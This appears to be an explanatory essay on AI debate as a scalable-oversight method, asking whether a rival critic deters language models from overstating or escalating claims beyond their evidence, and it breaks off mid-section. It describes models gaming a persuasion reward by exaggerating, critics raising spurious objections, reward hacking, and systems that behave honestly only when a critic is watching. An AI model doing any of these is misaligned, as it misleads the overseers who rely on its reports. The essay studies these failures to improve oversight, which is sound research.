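# Can AI debate stop systems from making claims their evidence does not support?

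## The debate game and what it means to escalate a claim

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for a person to check directly. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge, either a human or a less capable AI system, and each receives a reward that depends on the verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor can give accurate feedback to a stronger system.

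Language models often claim more than their evidence supports, and a judge who cannot redo the work has only the model's report to go on. Debate gives the model a reason to claim only what it can support, because a rival can win by pointing out where it overclaims. Whether that reason is strong enough in practice is disputed.

### The rules

Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version of the game in five steps, with two copies of a model as the agents and a person as the judge.

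1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each agent tries to make its own victory as probable as possible.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their example, two agents debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's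 mind, and resigns.

The judge never hears every argument for Bali or Alaska. A debate follows a single line of argument, which keeps it short, and an agent that abandons its line loses. For example, if Alice had switched to Hawaii after hearing about Bali, Bob should have won, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can count the score once two champions have finished the game. They base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

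The rule against switching assumes that training has finished and that both agents already use their best arguments. But if a half-trained agent claims too much in its opening statement, withdrawing the statement looks like conceding, so the agent has some reason to defend the excessive claim instead.

The model trains by self-play. It plays both sides over many games, and each update makes winning moves more likely. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one AI model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another.) One copy of the model solves a mathematics problem and another copy criticises the solution. The judge is a smaller model that stays unchanged throughout, and the researchers sample its verdict eight times. The solver's reward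 *r* is the share of verdicts in its favour and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so if six of the eight favour the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both players reason before they speak, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning.

The votes in this design are on whether the final answer is correct, and the quality of the argument is not scored separately. A solver that reaches a right answer through an unsupported step is therefore penalized only if the critic uses that step to take votes away from it.

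Irving and colleagues add that once training is over, the game can stop after the second step, when the system has stated its answer, so no debate is needed. Any restraint that debate produces would then have to persist as a habit without an opponent present. It therefore helps to distinguish training by debate from the cheaper practice of prompting finished models to debate while answering a question, without training them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only prompted debate. They describe it as a proxy, since the theory predicts accurate supervision only after the debaters have converged in training. Experiments with prompted debaters can show how a judge copes with good and bad arguments, but not that a reward has taught a model to claim less.

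A third practice, "multi-agent debate", shares little more than the name. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested it with five agents on seven benchmarks and found that the vote accounts for most of the benefit. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent, 73.8% for the best of nine discussion formats and 76.9% for a majority vote without discussion. Choi and colleagues also prove that, if agents update their beliefs by counting their neighbours' answers, the expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. This is a reason for caution about group discussion among models, but it has little bearing on the game of Irving and colleagues, because no agent in a multi-agent debate gains anything by exposing another's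 unsupported claim.

### Consultancy and the choice of sides

To learn what an opponent contributes, researchers need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a baseline called consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge for one of two answers. The experimenters assign the expert the correct answer half the time. The consultant can write and quote twice as much as a debater, so that the judge reads as much per round as in a debate.

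Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard technique of training a model towards outputs that people rate highly. They argue that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats consultancy as a setting that can induce automation bias in the judge, a readiness to defer to a machine.

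*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) comes closer to isolating the deterrent with a refinement called double consultancy. The judge reads speeches for both answers and can compare them, but the speakers can't rebut each other because neither sees the other's speeches. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from rebuttal.

The other major design choice is who picks the side each debater defends. In the assigned version, the experimenters give each debater an answer, so one of the two must defend something false. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also studied versions in which the speaker chooses. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. In open debate, one debater does so and the other argues for the opposite answer. They built these versions from existing transcripts, selecting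 those in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. The model's own answer was right on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions involving images. A consultant assigned its answer therefore argues for a false one far more often than a consultant that chooses, and Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes assigned consultancy a weak baseline.

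Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use proposer-critic debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The proposer writes a solution and defends it, the critic chooses whether to agree or disagree, and the judge rules on the solution. The two debaters can both win or both lose, and neither has to argue for something it would not endorse, which removes what they call "forced false advocacy".

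The game that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained also has one solution and one critic, but the critic's reward is always 1 − *r*, so it gains whenever the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is right. They tell the critic in one prompt to confirm correct solutions, but the reward encourages it to do otherwise. The critic therefore has its own incentive to overstate, by raising a spurious critique, which is an unsupported objection that may still persuade the judge.

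### Overstatement and escalation

Suppose a coding system has written a module that calculates shipping charges, and the module has passed all 40 tests the system ran. A critic and a judge then examine the work. The system first says "the 40 tests I ran passed". When the critic presses it, it says "the module is correct". In its closing statement it says "the release is safe", though it has run nothing more since its opening statement.

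The opening claim needs only a test log and some assurance that the log comes from the version of the code under review. A judge can check both quickly.

"The module is correct" is a claim about every order the module may ever have to price. Supporting it requires a specification of the right charges, and either a proof that the code meets the specification or testing so broad that remaining faults are improbable. Forty passed tests fall well short of that. Even if the tests were a random sample of the orders that customers will place, a module that fails on a fraction *f* of orders would pass all 40 with probability (1 − *f*)^40, which stays above 5% as long as *f* is below about 7.2%. So a module that misprices one order in fourteen would pass every test about one time in twenty. The evidence is even weaker here because the system wrote the tests itself, and a misunderstanding of the task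 is likely to have affected both the tests and the code. Makers of benchmarks know that wrong programs can pass their tests. For their programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues used CodeContests+, which supplies new test cases for an older collection of problems to reduce these false positives.

The claim "the release is safe" also covers the rest of the software, its configuration, the data it will handle and the people who will rely on it, so a release can be dangerous even if the module is flawless. Evidence for safety would include tests of the parts working together, a security review, a trial with a small share of customers and a rehearsed way of undoing the change, none of which the 40 tests provide.

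An overstatement is a claim stronger, broader or more certain than the speaker's evidence supports. A speaker escalates a claim by strengthening it, or by putting more confidence in it, over successive turns without new evidence. A system can overstate without escalating, for example by opening with "the release is safe" when its evidence does not support that. A system that reports its 40 tests, then obtains a formal proof and says that the module meets its specification has not escalated, because the proof is new evidence for the stronger claim. To observe escalation, a researcher needs a transcript of every turn and a record of what the speaker had found out by each one.

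A proof written out during the debate should count as new evidence, even though it follows from facts available at the start, because it gives the judge something new to check. An opponent's failure to find a fault can also count. Suppose the proposer is 70% sure that the module is correct, and the critic would find the bug in 60% of faulty modules and never raises a false alarm. If the critic finds nothing, the proposer is entitled to raise its confidence to about 85%. A proposer that claims 99%, or treats every unanswered point as proof, has escalated.

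A claim can grow in at least four ways, and they leave an opponent with different things to say.

| Form of escalation | In the example | What an opponent can point out |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger proposition | "passed its tests" becomes "is correct" | the missing proof or specification |
| Wider scope | "for domestic orders" becomes "for all orders" | a case that the evidence leaves out |
| Higher confidence | "probably correct" becomes "certainly correct" | that the evidence would warrant a lower figure |
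| More forceful wording | "correct" becomes "beyond all serious dispute, CORRECT" | very little, since the factual content is the same |

The forms of escalation often occur together. Escalating from "the module is correct" to "the release is safe" changes both the property being claimed and the thing it is claimed about.

Overconfidence is harder to prove than a missing test, because a speaker who is 95% sure and turns out wrong may have been unlucky. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right, can only be measured over many claims, which is why some experimenters ask debaters to state their confidence as a number at every turn. Forceful wording is even harder to challenge, because it may make the judge think the speaker is more certain without giving the critic a statement to refute. We have no reason to expect that an opponent who can curb one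 of these four kinds of escalation will curb the others. A system might even learn to exaggerate through its tone instead of through claims that a critic can test.

A system can overstate its evidence without lying. A liar asserts what it believes to be false, as the coding system would if it knew that 38 tests had passed and reported 40. A system that overstates its evidence may believe its claim, and the claim may even be true, since the module could turn out to have no faults. The difference matters in practice for language models because it is hard to establish what a model believes, while anyone with the log can compare the claim against it.

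A claim can also be false even though the evidence supported it. If the testing software silently skipped half the tests and recorded them as passes, a system that reports 40 passes in good faith has made an honest error, and punishing it for exaggeration would teach it the wrong lesson. Most debate experiments score whether the judge reaches the right answer. That score doesn't properly account for supported claims that are false or unsupported claims that are true, so an exaggerated argument for a right answer counts as a success.

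Many debate experiments assign each debater a side. When everyone knows that a debater has to argue for answer B, its statement that B is correct does not report a belief, any more than a defence lawyer's closing speech does. Counting false conclusions in these debates therefore mostly measures which sides were assigned. But a debater can still overstate the evidence in its supporting claims, whichever side it was given. For example, it might say that the source text establishes a point when the text only suggests it.

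### What a reward for persuasion pays for

The reward in these games has no term for evidence. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, a debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to the debater's answer. Raising the judge from 70% to 90% was worth about 0.36 points, whether the debater did it with a decisive quotation or a confident sentence. Changing "passed" to "correct" is much easier than running thousands more tests, which takes time and may reveal a bug. Where both would persuade the judge equally well, a system that optimises for the verdict has every reason to make the stronger claim without running the tests.

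The largest body of evidence on what happens when models try to persuade people comes from outside debate research. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). The conversations covered 707 issue stances and lasted seven turns on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An AI model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made, and its ratings correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.84.

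Each model received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective, which told the model to focus on facts and evidence, shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one of the three experiments and from 82% to 72% in another. GPT-4o also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence and fewer than 10 otherwise, so its inaccurate claims rose from about two per conversation to roughly nine or ten.

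Optimising directly for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much a reply would shift a listener's opinion, then used it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but did not reliably increase persuasion.

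After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones. Raters judged 81% of claims accurate across all conditions. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. It is more likely that listeners responded to the amount of apparent evidence, and that models pushed to supply more of it made claims they could not get right. If so, a reward for persuasion can lower accuracy even though false claims have no persuasive advantage.

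The study measured whether claims were true, which is related to overstatement but different, and it did not track how a claim changed from one turn to the next. Its models also argued alone. Each participant was in roughly the position of a judge in consultancy, facing a fluent speaker who had far more information, with no equally informed opponent to point out which claims were wrong. Debate adds that opponent but still rewards persuasion. Michael and colleagues hope that a debater facing an expert adversary cannot get away with claims that the adversary can refute to the judge's satisfaction.

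## Why an opponent should deter unsupported claims

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If they are right, a debater that makes a false claim will usually lose to one that attacks it, and training on wins and losses will make false claims rarer. They hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither player gains by changing its strategy alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that only experiment can show whether their central claim holds in a given setting.

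Lying in a debate may be harder than telling the truth because a false statement has to fit the facts around it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two people can see a photograph that the judge cannot, and each may reveal a single pixel. Alice truthfully says that the photograph shows a cat, and Bob says that it shows a dog. Alice points to a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob can't admit that, so he says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to invent another explanation, and each one gives Alice something more specific to test, until they disagree about one pixel and she reveals it. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew how to play, but they left formal experiments for later.

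An overstatement is harder to refute than a plainly false claim. Suppose a coding system reports that "the module is correct" because it passed 40 tests. The claim may be true, in which case the critic has no contrary fact to produce and can only show that the tests do not establish it. The argument for deterrence therefore applies to overstatements only if the judge treats missing support as a flaw. Irving and colleagues partly address this by proposing that the judge be told to punish misleading behaviour the opponent has exposed, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered.

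### How a dispute narrows to one step

A broad claim usually depends on several narrower claims, and each of those on others, so the full argument forms a tree that the judge has no time to read. In a debate, the opponent chooses which branch to dispute, the speaker defends it by breaking it into narrower claims, and they continue until they reach a claim the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

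| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | Correct counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge confirms that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, then tests whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Because her total is too high, at least one count in each pair must also be too high, and Bob can challenge that one. Each exchange halves the range, so a dispute about every number up to about a trillion would take about 40 exchanges and still leave the judge only one number to test.

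Suppose Alice guesses six without counting. Her total is right, but she still has to say how many primes are in each half. If she says three and three, Bob can dispute the lower half, which contains four, and she loses because she could not support her claim, even though it was true. We want this result if the aim is to discourage overstatement.

To generalise the example, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Working alone, *H* can answer the questions in the class that computer scientists call P. If a single debater can hand it evidence *x* to check, it can answer those in NP, where the answer to a question *q* is yes exactly when some *x* makes *H* accept. With an opponent who can reply *y*, the answer is yes when

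∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that Alice can make a statement that *H* will accept whatever Bob says in reply. Every further turn adds another choice, alternately "there is" for Alice and "for all" for Bob. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short, because any problem in PSPACE can take the form of such an alternating formula. Alice and Bob make the choices and *H* evaluates the end of it. A judge who reads one short transcript can thus settle a question whose full tree of arguments is exponentially large.

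The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best move, which may require far more computation than any real system could do, and that *H* never makes a mistake about the last step. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to reach PSPACE. The theorem also applies only to questions with a definite yes or no answer. The question of how much confidence 40 passed tests justify does not have such an answer until someone specifies how the tests relate to the orders customers will place.

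In the one machine experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the honest debater won more often when its opponent had to commit to a claim at the start. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to a judge, a small neural network that could see nothing else. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When one program argued for the true digit and the other had to name a false one at the start, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. It won only 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its target as the pixels appeared and win if the judge picked any wrong digit. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2% with the commitment and 59.7% without it. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the experiment tested selective evidence and not unsupported claims.

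### Cross-examination

Debaters who argue in ordinary language can subtly change their claims by letting an ambiguous phrase mean one thing when they defend a premise and another when they draw a conclusion. Researchers at OpenAI saw this repeatedly in 2019, when they had people debate physics puzzles. In one of their illustrations, Alice says that there are five primes up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each defence succeeds on its own, and because Bob can dispute only one count, he never gets to show that she counted 5 twice.

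In a case this simple, Bob could ask what "between" means before choosing a branch. An unfamiliar subject may have too many ambiguous terms to define in a transcript short enough for the judge. In 2020 the same researchers proposed cross-examination as a remedy. Outside the main debate, Bob questions a copy of Alice taken from an earlier turn. The copy does not know which branch Bob will dispute, so it can't fit its definition to the challenge. Bob disputes the second count if the copy says that 5 belongs only to the lower range, and the addition if it says that 5 belongs to both. If separate copies give different answers, he quotes them to the judge. In the idealised theory, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that allows exponentially long proofs.

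Cross-examination can make it harder for a system to escalate its claims during a debate. Suppose the critic asks a copy of the coding system, taken from its opening turn, whether it is claiming anything about orders outside the 40 tests. If the copy answers no, the critic can quote that answer when the system later declares the release safe. If it answers yes, the critic can ask for the evidence immediately. The system can then no longer use "correct" to mean "passed its tests" when challenged and as a guarantee in its closing statement. But if the system makes the excessive claim from the start and all its copies repeat it, there is no inconsistency to expose, and the critic still has to show that the evidence is missing.

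### Five premises

For an opponent to deter overstatement, all of the following have to be true.

1. The opponent can find the gap between the claim and its evidence.
2. The gap is large enough for the judge to rule on.
3. The judge can check the disputed point.
4. The judge decides by that check and not by the debaters' manner.
5. Debaters respond to the risk of exposure by claiming less.

Finding the gap between a claim and its evidence requires an opponent of roughly equal ability, since a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways its opponent can't refute. Self-play largely meets this requirement because both debaters are the same network. Irving and colleagues also suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, which they say would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. A sincere overstatement contains no lie to discover.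 If a model wrongly believes that 40 tests are enough for code of this kind, a copy of it probably believes the same. Evenly matched debaters therefore protect better against deception than against a mistake they share. An opponent may also be sure that an argument is wrong but unable to say where, which is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Even when the opponent finds a gap between a claim and its evidence, the gap may look too small to matter. The rules allow a debater to win by refuting a single point, which puts arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence at a disadvantage. Irving and colleagues therefore propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a speaker can lose over a weak point only by overstating it. But a speaker can overstate many points slightly. For example, a speaker might make an argument with ten independent steps, all of which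 must hold, and claim 99% confidence in each when the evidence warrants 95%. A challenge to any one step would seem minor because it concerns only four percentage points. Yet the speaker's figures imply about 90% confidence in the conclusion, while the evidence supports only about 60%. To show this, the opponent has to convince the judge about all ten steps together, which is the work that narrowing the dispute was meant to spare the judge.

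Whether the judge can check the disputed point depends on the kind of argument. Deductive arguments suit the procedure well. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma by citing other results, and they continue until they reach an inference so simple that the judge can check its logic without knowing what the terms mean. Alice can't switch to an error on another page, because she has committed to Lemma 23.8 as the first mistake.

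Claims that depend on weighing evidence are harder to reduce in this way. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other dispute any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general. For example, judging whether a release is safe requires deciding how much a security review should count against a thin test record, and the judge cannot look that up. The judge also needs access to the evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, a critic who says that only 38 tests passed will achieve little if the judge cannot open the log.

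A judge who can check a claim may still decide on other grounds. People tend to judge arguments by their prior beliefs instead of by logic, which is called belief bias. Irving and colleagues also worry about a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. If the opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, the debater should lose, but the judge may still believe the convincing one. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debates between AI systems with a human moderator, describes the aim as grounding every answer in something the human fully understood, with little deference to the model. Majority votes among judges or better training for them might help, but the debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, including the biased ones. Irving and colleagues think optimal play would likely include strategies for influencing belief bias. Those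 strategies would help only if reducing the bias is easier than amplifying it.

Even when the judge correctly rules against a debater that overstates its evidence, the debater may respond by using vaguer words or better hiding the gap between claim and evidence, rather than by claiming less. Claiming less is attractive only if a debater can win while admitting what it does not know. Irving and colleagues therefore want the judge to reward admissions of ignorance that the debater successfully justifies. If the judge is too generous, no debater will commit to anything, and the designers would notice that. They might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent could not win by pointing that out.

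A debater may also have a reason to defend its own earlier statements, since withdrawing one can lose it the debate. Irving and colleagues consider a variant that would treat every turn as a separate agent with its own reward, so that the agent speaking at turn seven would have no reason to defend a misstatement from turn two. This would remove one motive for escalation, but the judge would have to score individual statements, which may be much harder than deciding who won overall.

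A model may also learn something other than what its reward favours. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates outer alignment, which is whether we would like a model that really pursued the training objective, from inner alignment, which is whether training produces a model that pursues it. A game in which restraint is the best strategy addresses only outer alignment. The model might learn to claim only what it can support, or it might learn to do so only when a competent critic is about to reply. These habits produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour once the finished system answers questions without an opponent.

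### When restraint pays

A simple calculation shows how reliable exposure has to be. The figures are invented for illustration and come from no experiment. A debater that makes a modest claim wins 60% of the time. If it overstates the claim, it wins 80% of the time when nobody exposes the overstatement and 20% of the time when the opponent exposes it. Let *p* be the probability of exposure, meaning that the opponent points out the missing support and the judge accepts the point. The overstated claim then wins with probability

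0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*.

This is below 0.6 only if *p* is greater than 1/3. If critics expose only three in ten overstatements, a debater trained to win will learn to overstate, even though it loses most of the debates in which it is caught.

Judges can also accept objections that have no merit. Suppose critics wrongly convince the judge that a quarter of modest claims are overstated, and those claims then win only 20% of the time, as exposed overstatements do. Modest claims now win 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50% of the time, and modesty is the better strategy only if *p* is greater than 1/2. More generally, if this happens to a share *f* of modest claims, the threshold is 1/3 + 2*f*/3. If a critic objected to every claim and the judge accepted every objection, the critic would catch all overstatements but deter none, because modest claims would fare just as badly.

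Deterrence is weakest for a debater that is already losing. If its modest claim would win only 40% of the time and the other figures are the same as in the first case, overstating improves its chances of winning unless *p* is greater than 2/3. Irving and colleagues describe the same temptation in Go, where a player who is behind starts a large fight because a narrow loss is no better than a heavy one. They suggest that the judge could award any score from −1 to 1 instead of naming a winner, so that a gamble that worsens the expected result would lower the debater's average score. The judge would then have to provide more information than just who won.

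A debate can work fairly well at each stage and still reward exaggeration, because the first four premises together determine *p*, the probability of exposure. Suppose that each holds with probability 0.8 given that the earlier ones hold, so the opponent finds the gap in 80% of cases, the gap is large enough in 80% of those, and so on. Then *p* is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That is enough to deter overstatement if critics never raise false alarms, but not if they wrongly expose a quarter of modest claims. With 0.75 at each stage, *p* falls to about 32%, which is too low even without false alarms.

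*p* also changes during training, because the critic is learning too. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. Successful deterrence would therefore let *p* fall below the threshold. Training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages can sometimes prevent this, though Irving and colleagues don't guarantee that it will.

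Some legal theory also separates deterring conduct from finding the truth. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models a legal process in which a party's fine depends on the evidence it presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. Truth finding plays no direct role in deterrence in this model. Debate could work this way if debaters found it much easier to defend a supported claim than an unsupported one. The judge could sometimes be wrong, as long as overstating a claim lowered a debater's chances of winning enough to deter it.

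### When the structure of a question favours the truth

The calculation takes its win rates as given. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, instead derive the outcome of a debate from the structure of the question. In their model a world is a list of features, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on those features. Two debaters each state an answer and then take turns revealing features, *N* apiece. The judge revises its estimate correctly after each one, except that it ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing what to reveal. If the judge's final estimate is *v* and the answers are *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater receives

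|*v* − *a*₂| − |*v* − *a*₁|

and the second receives the negative of that. This payoff penalises overconfidence directly. If the evidence brings the judge to 0.85, a debater that answered 0.99 loses 0.14 to a rival that answered 0.85. The reward is still for agreeing with the judge, however, so it favours restraint only if the judge's estimate follows the evidence.

Kovařík and Carey prove that debate leads to the correct answer if the question depends on no more than *N* features, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant alone. But they also construct questions with *N* + 1 relevant features for which the worst-case error is as large as possible, and others for which the average error is 1/2.

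One of their difficult questions asks whether all of a set of *K* features are present. When they are, an honest debater has to reveal all *K* to prove it, and its opponent only has to avoid helping. "The module prices every order correctly" is a claim of this form. If it is false, the critic can defeat it with one mispriced order, which puts a proposer who claims too much at a disadvantage. But a proposer whose broad claim is true and well supported is also at a disadvantage if the debate is too short to present the support, and might do better to claim less than it knows.

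Stalling is another danger. Kovařík and Carey describe questions on which a debater can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The judge's estimate falls sharply when the problem appears and recovers only when the honest debater spends a turn revealing the solution. In a worse version, one objection takes several turns to answer, and if the debate ends first, the judge is left thinking the objection was sound. In the earlier calculation, this would count as a false exposure and raise the threshold for restraint.

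They also identify some kinds of question on which debate does well. If the pieces of evidence are statistically independent given the answer, their weights add up on a log-odds scale. Each debater presents its strongest evidence, the order of speaking makes no difference, and any remaining error comes from the imbalance between what the two sides left unsaid. Debate also converges quickly when later considerations matter less and less. In a version where each argument reveals only part of a feature and each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where *L* measures how sensitive the answer is to the features. That is *L*/8 after nine rounds and *L*/16 after sixteen.

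Kovařík and Carey observe that debaters can make "much bolder claims" when they know that no reply can follow. They are not greatly troubled by the unfairness of this, because designers can randomise the order or have both debaters speak at once. They treat the last speaker's advantage mainly as a diagnostic. If reversing the order greatly changes the result, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But a fair order is not enough to prevent escalation. When no reply can follow, *p* is zero and overstating benefits whoever is speaking, and if both debaters close simultaneously, both can exaggerate unanswered. The judge would have to disregard any claim that first appears after the opponent's last chance to respond.

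Debaters in the model cannot misreport a feature. Kovařík and Carey justify this by arguing that a lie would be a poor move if the opponent could point it out and the judge could test and penalise it. Whether the opponent and judge can do this for unsupported claims is in dispute. Debaters in the model can also only reveal individual features, so they cannot make general claims such as "the module is correct". Kovařík and Carey call adding such claims a promising extension, because they would commit a debater to positions that the opponent could later show to be inconsistent. The extension would also allow the kind of claim that a debater can most easily overstate.

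### Sceptical judges and opposed interests

Economists studied a similar problem long before AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition among interested parties leads them to reveal everything a decision-maker needs, assuming their reports can be verified. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. For example, suppose a judge knows that the coding system would show a formal proof of its module if it had one. When the system shows only a test log, the judge concludes that it has no proof, without needing a critic to point this out.

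A judge who lacks prior knowledge or strategic sophistication cannot generally rely on competition between the parties to make up for it. But Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for both when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This is encouraging for debate, because its judges are supposed to be weaker than the debaters and its rewards are usually zero-sum.

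Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition for full revelation in this line of work as requiring that some party want the facts known, whatever they are. A zero-sum game often meets this condition, since each debater can gain by exposing a gap in the other's case. The condition fails when both cases depend on the same unsupported assumption. If two debaters disagree about which of two modules is safer, and both rely on a test suite that nobody has validated, a debater that questions the suite damages its own case along with its opponent's. Each may prefer not to question the suite, and the judge will then hear two overconfident arguments without learning that both depend on it. The proposer-critic format avoids this problem because the critic has no module of its own to defend.

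The requirement that information be verifiable is harder to meet. Vaccari (2023) considers two equally informed senders with conflicting interests, and notes that a decision-maker can rely on interested parties when they are well informed and misreporting would hurt them more than it could help them. In a debate between language models, a false report about a test log may hurt the debater if the judge can open the log. A debater can write "so the module is correct" without that risk, because the judge has no record to compare it with directly. The economic results therefore apply more readily to the evidence debaters disclose than to the conclusions they draw from it. A judge could narrow this difference by giving a conclusion only as much weight as the disclosed evidence supports. Debaters would then gain nothing by strengthening a claim beyond that point, but the judge would have to know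 how much the evidence supports, and would often need the critic's help to work that out.

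## How large an overstatement must be before it is caught

To discount an exaggerated claim, a judge has to know how much the evidence supports. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which the judge measures this at a single disputed step. The paper models each uncertain claim as a number, so we can calculate how large an overstatement has to be before the debater who makes it loses.

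The debate is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs enormous computing power. The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues did not limit the honest debater's computing power. Under the newer rules, an honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and it still has the better chance of winning against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

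The debaters argue about the outcome of a long procedure. Some steps call for a human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debaters predict what people would say, while the judge can ask actual people. These human steps are why there are two debaters. There are known methods for a single untrusted system to convince a weak checker that it ran a long computation correctly, but they need a precise mathematical description of every step, and the main theorems behind them fail once the computation can consult an outside source such as human opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this by making two systems compete.

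### When every step has one right answer

In the simplest version, people always give the same answer to the same question. The proposer writes out the result of every step, the critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The tolerance is zero, so the proposer loses the debate over a single wrong step, even if the final answer is right.

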